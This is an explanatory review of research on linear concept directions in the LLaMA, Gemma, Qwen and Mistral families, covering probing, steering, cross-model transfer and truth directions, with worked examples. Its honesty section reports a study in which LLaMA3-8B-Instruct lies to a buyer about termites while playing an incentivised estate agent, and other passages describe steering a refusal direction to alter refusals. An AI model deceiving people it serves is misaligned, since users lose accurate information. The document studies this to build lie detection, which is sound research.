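# Linear concept directions across open language model families

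## What is a linear concept direction, and when do two models share one?

A linear concept direction is a direction in the internal state of a language model along which a concept varies. For example, moving the state one way along a sentiment direction makes it more like the state produced by a favourable film review, and moving it the other way makes it more like the state produced by a hostile one. Researchers have reported such directions for sentiment, truth, place, date and the refusal of harmful requests. They work mostly on open models, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, because finding a direction requires the model's internal state as well as its answers. Much of the work uses four model families, each a set of models from one developer with a common design and training recipe. These are Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral AI's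 Mistral. Although the developers trained these families separately, researchers have found directions for the same concepts across them. It is harder to determine whether these are the same directions in any useful sense.

### From text to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Inside a transformer, the design behind all four families, each token starts as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers: 32 of them in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 48 in Gemma-3-12B. A layer computes something from the lists and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer ℓ, the stream at a given token is

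h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

where e is the token's starting list and o₁ to o_ℓ are the outputs of the layers so far. Some of those outputs bring in information from earlier tokens, so the value at the last token of a sentence can depend on the whole sentence.

An activation is the value of h at one layer and one token. It is a list of numbers, which Elhage and colleagues say ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the corner of the sheet to that point. A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space nobody can draw, but lengths, angles and averages follow the same arithmetic there, so two-number examples are enough to show how they work.

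### Finding a direction and testing it

Suppose a researcher has a pile of positive reviews and a pile of negative ones, and records the activation at the last token of each. The simplest recipe for a direction is the difference in means:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ is the average on texts without it. If activations average (3, 1) on positive reviews and (1, 1) on negative ones, then d = μ₁ − μ₀ = (2, 0).

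A linear probe turns an activation into a score, s = w·h + b: multiply each entry of h by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant. The researcher fits w and b to labelled texts. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the activation (3, 1) scores +1 and (1, 1) scores −1, and the sign gives the verdict. A common grade for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

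AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

If two positive texts score 3 and 1, and two negative texts score 2 and 0, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 and still have its cut-off in the wrong place.

Steering alters the activation instead of scoring it:

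h′ = h + a·d

where a sets the strength. The remaining layers then run on the altered value. Start from the average negative review, (1, 1), add d once, and the result is (3, 1), the average positive one. Only the model's output can show whether it now writes more cheerful text. A related operation, ablation, deletes the part of h that lies along the direction, which turns (3, 1) into (0, 1).

A high AUROC does not establish that steering will work, because the residual stream can contain information that no later layer uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *formation* of a representation (whether a linear probe can decode the concept from the activation) from its *use* (whether the rest of the network depends on it).

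The two tests can favour different vectors. Suppose sentiment changes only the first coordinate, by +1 or −1, while the topic of the review adds the same random amount n to both coordinates, so that h = (±1 + n, n). The difference in means is (2, 0), but if we use it as a probe, the score depends on topic as well as sentiment. The weights (1, −1) make a better probe because n cancels and the score is exactly ±1. But (1, −1) is a worse steering vector than (2, 0), because it changes the second coordinate, which sentiment never affects, as much as the first.

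Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in instruction-tuned LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. They built a series of directions, from the plain difference in means to a version corrected for that shared variation. They compared steering at a fixed level of side effects on unrelated text, so that a direction could not score higher just because it was applied more strongly. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on truthfulness and sentiment, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. On truthfulness, those probes steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. On sentiment, they steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

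### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts lie along directions is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relationship between words had a characteristic offset in the word vectors of an early neural language model. In the usual example, which also appears in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for Man from the vector for King and adding the vector for Woman gives a vector whose nearest word is Queen. This arithmetic did not always work. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% of analogies right on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

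The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that "linear" has had at least three meanings. It can mean that differences such as queen − king and woman − man all point the same way, that a linear probe measures the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. They proved that the three meanings can be unified, given a suitable rule for measuring angles, and tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their proof concerns the last layer, where the model turns its activation into word probabilities. Lee and colleagues note that in experiments, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, so the theory does not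 yet cover the layers where most of the evidence comes from. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) addresses the intermediate layers and separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the further claim that a linear readout can recover them.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a model uses lies along a direction, is very probably false. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls a strong version "almost certainly false", but grants that directions approximate some human-interpretable features over a useful range. Nobody can refute the weak form, that *some* features lie along directions, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails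 the test isn't one of them.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one case at a time, specifying the model, layer, feature and data, how much error counts as failure, and whether the claim concerns decoding or use. For example, an afternoon's work could refute the claim that "a linear probe at layer 21 of Gemma-3-12B separates positive from negative Yelp reviews with under 5% error." The choice of feature matters too. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for *my* pieces against *yours* reached 99%. Because the model is part of the claim, finding a direction in LLaMA does not establish that Qwen has one, and Qwen has to be tested separately.

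### Why raw vectors from two models do not compare

Concept directions from two models can be compared by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, but only if both vectors have the same number of coordinates. Often they don't. One may have 4,096 and the other 3,840. Scales differ too. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate, among texts of one class, was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model.

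Comparing coordinates directly would not help much even if two models had the same width, because nothing in training ties coordinate 17 of one model to coordinate 17 of another. Layers take their input from the residual stream and return their output to it through matrix multiplications, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with the same outputs but different internal values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a small transformer whose normalisation step they had modified to treat all directions alike. The rotation barely changed the loss (the model's prediction error), and had much less effect than changing the random seed at the start of training.

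Park and colleagues make the corresponding point about the last layer, where the probability of the next word y after a context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Here λ(x) is a vector for the context and γ(y) is a vector for the word. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. For example, if λ = (3, 1) and γ = (2, 5), their product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If we halve the first coordinate of every context vector and double the first coordinate of every word vector, the product is still 1.5 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 11. The predictions and the training loss stay the same, but the angles between the vectors change. More generally, training determines these vectors at best up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift.

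In practice, the coordinate axes are not entirely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah set out to explain why trained transformers show extreme values in a few coordinates, 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their model. Something in training favours the coordinate axes, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. This makes certain coordinates special within one model but gives no reason to expect the same coordinates to be special in another model.

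A raw cosine near 0 between two models is therefore nearly uninformative. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions also typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that models of different widths need not share a space, so comparison has to go through shared inputs. For instance, one can run the same texts through both models and compare which texts end up as neighbours in each. Evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that separately trained networks converge on similar representations, comes from comparisons through shared inputs. Other methods describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, or fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

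### Three senses of "shared"

Let model A have just two coordinates, and let model B be model A with its residual stream rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Four reviews give these activations:

| Review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, first | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Positive, second | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Negative, first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Negative, second | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |

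The difference in means is (2, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, and the cosine between them is 0. A's probe, with weights (1, 0), can't distinguish positive from negative reviews in B, because both groups have scores of 0 and −2, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the two models behave identically. The rotation that made B from A turns (2, 0) into (0, 2) and the probe weights into (0, 1), which separate B's positive and negative reviews perfectly.

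*Recurrence* means that the same method finds a direction for the concept in each model separately, without connecting the two models. For example, a researcher with labelled reviews gets (2, 0) from model A and (0, 2) from model B, and each direction works in the model it came from.

Two directions *align* if they coincide once both are in common coordinates. For a single concept, choosing the rotation afterwards makes this trivial, because some rotation turns any arrow into any other of the same length. Yao and colleagues cite a more general problem: when the models have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled texts, a similarity measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps generally cannot distinguish any two models. Alignment is informative when the map is fitted on other data, such as neutral texts without sentiment labels. Suppose that in a third model, C, neutral texts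 follow the same 90-degree rotation, but positive and negative reviews differ by (2, 0). The recipe finds a direction in C, so sentiment recurs. However, the map predicts (0, 2), which is at right angles to (2, 0), so sentiment does not align.

*Transfer* means that a direction or probe from the source model works in the target model without labelled data from the target. Suppose a fourth model, D, has exactly B's activations at this layer, but its later layers ignore the second coordinate. A's rotated direction matches D's, but adding it to D's activations doesn't change the output. A's probe can also fail if D's activations have 5 added to the second coordinate for reviews only, because a map fitted on neutral text misses the shift. The difference in means is still (0, 2), but the values are now 8 and 6, both above the rotated probe's cut-off of 2, so it labels every review positive.

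Transfer does not require perfect alignment. Probe weights of (0.5, 0.87), which point 30 degrees away from B's sentiment direction, still rank both positive reviews above both negative ones. Alignment alone does not establish transfer, which also requires testing performance in the target model, separately for probes and steering vectors. Yao and colleagues stress that probes and steering vectors also need separate translation rules, although the two rules are the same under a rotation. If B had instead doubled A's first coordinate, the direction (2, 0) would become (4, 0), while the probe weights (1, 0) would have to become (0.5, 0) to give the same scores. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but stretching along one axis generally does not.

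### New data, new model, tuned model

Transfer between models is easy to confuse with generalisation, which concerns new data within one model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested both in one experiment. They fitted truth probes on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. On statements about cities, the probe from the base LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 81.1% of the time in the base model, which is a result about generalisation. In the instruction-tuned version, the same probe was right 95.9% of the time and that model's own probe 94.7%. This is evidence of transfer, because the base model's probe was about as accurate as the instruction-tuned model's own. The rise from 81.1% to 95.9% does not show that the probe itself improved, since the instruction-tuned model's own probe also scored well above 81.1%.

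A base model is trained only to predict text; an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the two have the same width and a common starting set of coordinates, and Du and colleagues could compare their raw vectors without fitting a map. Transferring a direction between them is therefore much easier than transferring one from LLaMA to Qwen, but it can still fail. The truth directions of the base and tuned models were highly similar, but the refusal directions were not. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all of 100 harmless prompts, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8. Evidence about refusal in one kind of model thus cannot replace evidence about the other, and model names do not always show which kind a study used. Meta marks its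 tuned models "Instruct" and Google adds "it", but the Qwen3.5-9B in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments is a tuned model with no suffix.

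## Do models of different families have a direction for truth?

Researchers have found linear directions for truth in LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, with the best results on sentences that state one simple fact. On harder material, the results vary between models and between kinds of text within one model. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "truth" to mean different properties in different papers.

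Most experiments concern the truth of a *statement*. The researcher gives the model a sentence such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", or a question with an answer supplied, and reads the activation at the end of the text. The *correctness of the model's own answer* is a different property, which researchers may try to predict with a probe before the model has written anything. *Honesty* depends on whether the model's output matches what the model represents as true. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia can give that answer honestly and be wrong. A model that writes "Paris is in Egypt" because the user asked for an incorrect answer has made a false statement without deceiving anyone.

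### True and false sentences in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied only statements, in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Earlier truth probes had failed on sentences containing "not", perhaps because they had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore assembled sets of short, uncontroversial sentences that differed in topic and form. Some sets were about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, or the relative sizes of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Others negated these sentences or joined two claims with "and" or "or".

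A direction that seems to represent truth might instead represent probability, since language models learn to predict text and true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. Negation can reverse this pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, though that ending makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for affirmative city sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made a set of non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token.

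Marks and Tegmark used patching to find which activations influenced the model's verdict. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, at the same layer and token, and let the later layers run. If TRUE became more likely relative to FALSE, that activation had influenced the verdict. The activations that did this were at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, and at the end of the prompt, where the activation already encoded the verdict. They fitted their probes at the end of the sentence, which they thought likely to hold information about the whole claim.

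These probes generalised across topics in the two larger models. Probes fitted only to number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words. Probes fitted to the likely and unlikely texts did worse than chance on some sets where true sentences are unlikely, so likelihood alone cannot explain the truth probes' success. The structure was weaker in the 7B model, where number comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

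Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction. They took directions from the city sentences and their negations, and used them to shift activations while the model judged sentences about Spanish words. Let D be the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The score for turning false sentences into true ones is

score = (D′_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

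where D_false and D_true are the averages on false and true sentences, and D′_false is the average on false sentences after the shift. Suppose D is −0.6 on false sentences and 0.4 on true ones. A shift that raises the false sentences to 0.25 has closed 0.85 of the gap, so it scores 0.85. At a score of 1, the model labels false sentences TRUE as confidently as it labels real true ones. The same calculation in reverse measures how well subtracting the direction makes true sentences look false.

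| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, produced probes about as accurate on the Spanish sentences as the difference in means. In the 13B model, however, its directions had much less effect than the difference-in-means directions. The gap was smaller in the 70B model, where the logistic regression directions had the larger effect in one of the two tests.

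In the 13B model, the difference in means between likely and unlikely texts scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor truth probe. This casts some doubt on the conclusion that these interventions act on truth. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the plain Spanish sentences, so making a sentence look probable may have much the same effect there as making it look true. The sentences were also chosen to be uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Marks and Tegmark tested only one model family.

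### Why probes fail on negated sentences

Plain and negated city sentences did not always separate along the same line in LLaMA-2. At layer 12 of the 13B model, the two axes were nearly at right angles, so a direction fitted to plain sentences was almost useless on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation for a sentence as

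a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of sentences, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. The vector t_P is sensitive to polarity (whether the sentence is plain or negated), and points from false to true only for plain sentences. Relative to the average μ, the four kinds of sentence have these positions:

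| Sentence | Position |
|---|---|
| Plain, true | t_G + t_P |
| Plain, false | −t_G − t_P |
| Negated, true | t_G − t_P |
| Negated, false | −t_G + t_P |

A difference in means fitted to plain sentences points along t_G + t_P. Its score on a true negated sentence is therefore

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

and a false negated sentence gets the same number with the opposite sign. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe ranks negated sentences correctly. If the two are equally long, it cannot separate them, and if t_P is longer, it ranks them upside down. Fitting the probe to equal numbers of plain and negated sentences cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

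In the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false sentences of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier around t_G that was 93.9% accurate on topics left out of its training, about the same as ordinary logistic regression fitted to the same mixture (94.6%). They found similar pairs of directions in the base LLaMA3-8B and in tuned models from LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B. They did not test Qwen. They fitted the directions separately in each model, at the layer that best separated the sentences, so "universal" in their title means that similar directions recur across models. They also noted a difference in Gemma-7B, where a classifier using both directions would have been much more accurate than one based on t_G alone.

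In LLaMA3-8B, t_G ranked the city sentences perfectly, but the classifier still mislabelled about 200 of them, all of them false sentences labelled true. Its cut-off came from other topics and was in the wrong place for this one.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models instead of choosing one layer. The models were all instruction-tuned and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to plain sentences about cities was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of sentence.

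Their measurements of t_G and t_P fit the formula above. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used for LLaMA3-8B, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was shrinking. If we treat these shares as rough squared lengths, |t_G|² − |t_P|² is negative at layer 7, near zero at layer 12 and positive later. A direction found on plain sentences should therefore sort true and false negated sentences backwards at layer 7, fail to separate them near layer 12, and separate them correctly in later layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for plain and negated sentences were opposed in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

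Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. That seems right for negation in Llama. When two studies get different results on whether a truth probe handles "not", they may therefore have probed different layers.

### Counting, arithmetic and the wording of the prompt

Negation changes a sentence without making it much harder to check. Poulis and colleagues also made sentences that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." These still depend on city locations, but the model has to recall five of them and count how many are in Germany.

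For this counting task, a probe fitted to two-city lists in Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC near 1, but the model can judge these lists without counting, by checking whether both cities belong to the country. With probes fitted to three-city lists, the AUROC dropped to about 0.8, and longer lists made little further difference. The two-city probe scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted to lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations did contain linear information about whether the longer claims were true, but the direction from the easier task missed most of it. Probes fitted to factual sentences also transferred poorly to the counting tasks in all four models.

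Arithmetic gave similar results. Truth became readable in later layers than for simple facts, and probes fitted to equations with one operation lost accuracy on equations with two and lost more on equations with three. The models may not have done these sums or counts reliably, and no probe could recover an answer they never computed. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, so the lower AUROCs on the hard tasks could reflect the models' limited ability as much as a limit on linear truth directions. They also could not rule out the greater length of some claims as a factor.

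The wording of the prompt mattered even for easy sentences. Poulis and colleagues compared bare sentences with the same sentences placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions for simple facts under the two prompts were almost at right angles in many layers. Asking about correctness also helped some probes generalise. At layer 25, probes fitted to two-operation arithmetic generalised weakly to simple facts on bare sentences, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes fitted to counting tasks. A truth direction is therefore specific to a prompt format as well as to a model and layer, so comparisons between families should use the same format.

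### One dataset or many

Studies of question answering vary the task itself, whereas Poulis and colleagues varied sentences within a narrow range of facts. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) began with TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, a probe fitted to correct and incorrect answers was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

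Liu and colleagues then fitted probes to 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three kinds of task the probes had not seen. Accuracy rose to about 70%. The same procedure gave 74% in LLaMA2-13b-chat and 77% in the base Mistral-7B. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. These figures come from probes on the combined outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Probes on the residual stream were at least three percentage points less accurate.

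The probe's 70% accuracy was higher than the 65% obtained by asking LLaMA2-7b-chat whether the answer was correct. In LLaMA2-13b-chat, the probe was only about one point better than asking. The results suggest that both families have a modest truth signal common to many tasks.

Cho, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more families in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Within TruthfulQA, their probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 in eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, and 0.80 to 0.84 in three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. For eight of these eleven models (no Gemmas), they also tested generalisation to three other datasets, which cover science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The table gives average AUROCs for six of these eight models. In the last column, the probe was trained on several datasets and tested on one left out.

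| Model | Within TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on other datasets | Probe from several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Across all eight models, the probe trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The five larger models were all instruction-tuned and the GPT-2 models were all base models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and tuning.

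The signal was also present in the other datasets. On HaluEval, a set of right and wrong answers about given passages, the TruthfulQA probe scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing. A probe fitted to HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction (absolute cosine 0.08). Two datasets that both label answers as correct or incorrect can therefore produce almost unrelated directions in the same model.

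Joint training could succeed for two reasons. The model may have a general truth direction that the peculiarities of a single dataset obscure, as plain sentences obscured t_G. Or the joint probe may add together several narrower directions, each useful on some datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) combines the two explanations. It reports tests of probes across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, forms of lying, and existing honesty benchmarks. Probes trained on one domain often did poorly on another, but joint training again recovered strong performance. By selectively removing directions from the activations, the researchers isolated some that worked for all domains, some that worked for a few and some that worked for only one.

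They also found that a version of the cosine between probe directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, explained 98% of the variation in how well one domain's probe worked on another. The narrow directions were more effective for steering than the general ones. This makes it doubtful that a single general direction controls every judgement of truth, even if it is the most convenient one for a probe to read.

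### Whether the model's own answer will be correct

Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues mostly gave the model both a question and an answer from a dataset, then used a probe on its activations to judge whether the answer was true. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) instead used a probe to predict, from the activation at the end of the question and before the model had generated anything, whether the model's own answer would be correct.

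Such a probe can succeed without detecting any self-knowledge, because some questions are obviously harder than others. Kazei therefore compared it with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about things of varying popularity, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by 24.9 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, 4.4 in Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 in Qwen3-4B. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B has more parameters than the Llama model.

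Kazei also tested how well each probe transferred, without refitting, between PopQA, the trivia collection TriviaQA and ConfabQA, a new benchmark of 784 questions. Kazei measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the test set's more common label. In Llama, this margin averaged 18.9 points within a dataset and 15.2 points after transfer, a retention of 81%. Retention was −54% in Gemma 2 2B and −14% in Qwen3-1.7B, which means that their transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common label.

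This is the clearest difference between families in these experiments. Llama also refuses far more often than Qwen, and a refusal does not count as a correct answer, so the probe might have been predicting refusals. But about 83% of Llama's margin over the question-only classifiers remained after Kazei removed the refusals. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Testing this explanation would require varying that training stage within one family. Until then, the result applies to the particular small models tested, all of which had fewer than about five billion parameters.

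Cho and colleagues' score of 0.91 for Qwen2-7B does not contradict Kazei's poor result for Qwen3-1.7B. Cho and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell if answers the model had already read were correct, while Kazei tested whether a probe could predict if the model's next answer would be correct. The models also differed in size and generation. A family can have a good direction for the truth of statements and a poor one for whether its next answer will be correct.

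### From false statements to lies

There is less evidence about honesty. Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier only on simple factual sentences, then tested it on 26 role-play scenarios in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. In one, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs a sale, and a buyer asks about pests in a house that has termites. In the matching version, the house has no infestation and the agent has no reason to lie. The classifier correctly labelled 93.8% of the replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

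The 104 clear replies left out the difficult cases. On 18 ambiguous lies, such as an agent admitting to a minor termite problem a year ago, accuracy fell to 59%. The model also lied in nearly all the scenarios that gave it a reason to, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier detected the lie or the incentive. The classifier correctly labelled the six honest replies from those scenarios 82% of the time on average, which suggests that it detected the lie, but six replies are too few to be sure. Because the clear lies were false statements about facts given in the prompt, the result does not show that the classifier would detect a misleading answer made up of true statements. Bürger and colleagues ran this test in one model, so it provides no evidence that an honesty direction recurs across families.

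### Does truth need several dimensions?

Several papers report that truth occupies more than one dimension, but they count different things. Bürger and colleagues averaged away the variation unrelated to truth and counted the main directions in what remained. Two explained more than 60% of it, and adding German sentences, or sentences with "and" or "or", did not reveal an important third. They call two a minimum, because other kinds of statement might add more. One of the two directions, t_G, was enough to separate true from false for both plain and negated sentences. The second helps describe how the activations are arranged, but a probe can largely do without it, at least in LLaMA3-8B.

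Cho and colleagues tested how many dimensions to keep before fitting a probe to TruthfulQA. The best number was between 2 and 8 in all eleven models. One dimension gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.93, and using the best number added 0.02 to 0.07. A linear probe fitted in eight dimensions still produces one weighted sum, so it reads a single direction in the full activation. The extra dimensions let the probe correct for other variation, as the best probe in the earlier sentiment example cancelled out the topic. Cho and colleagues also found that comparing an activation with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained probe. These results favour a single direction for reading truth, though they cover only one dataset.

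The strongest case for several dimensions comes from interventions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer Yes or No to simple factual statements. They searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions that would each turn No into Yes when added and Yes into No when removed, without changing unrelated outputs. They then tested random mixtures of the directions. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

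| Model | One direction | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, five directions worked nearly as well as one, and most were at right angles to the ordinary difference in means. However, Yu and colleagues always added a direction to get Yes on false statements and removed it to get No on true ones. A direction that made the model more likely to answer Yes, whether or not the statement was true, would pass both tests. None of their statements were negated, and adding negated statements alone would not solve the problem, because the correct answer to a true negated statement is still Yes. A better test would ask "Is this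 statement false?", because a direction for truth and a direction for Yes should then change the answer in opposite ways. Without such a test, the results show that several directions can control the answer, but not that all of them represent truth.

The experiments suggest that one direction is usually enough to distinguish true from false statements within a fixed kind of text, and that different kinds of text need partly different directions. Similar numbers of dimensions in two families would not make their directions interchangeable. Cho and colleagues projected activations from GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B to a common number of dimensions and transferred probes between the models. The AUROC was 0.44 to 0.48, no better than guessing.

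## Do different families encode place, date and sentiment linearly?

Researchers have found linear readouts of place and date in Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, but the evidence for Gemma, Qwen and newer Llama models is thin. The evidence for sentiment covers all four families. Sentiment is usually treated as a two-way label, like truth, so a probe only has to separate two kinds of sentence, while a direction for latitude has to place Cairo between Nairobi and Oslo, at roughly the right distance from each.

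### A map and a calendar in Llama-2

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found that the language models of the time encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the largest they tested had only 345 million parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geography again in base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

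They assembled six sets of names. Three were of places: in the whole world, in the United States and in New York City. The other three were of historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines with their dates of publication. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activation at its last token, and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

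‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one name, and the same row of Y holds its true coordinates or date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The usual grade for such a probe is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. Suppose three people died in 1800, 1900 and 2000, and the probe predicts 1820, 1900 and 1980. The squared errors add up to 800, against 20,000 for guessing 1900 every time, so R² is 0.96. A probe that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score.

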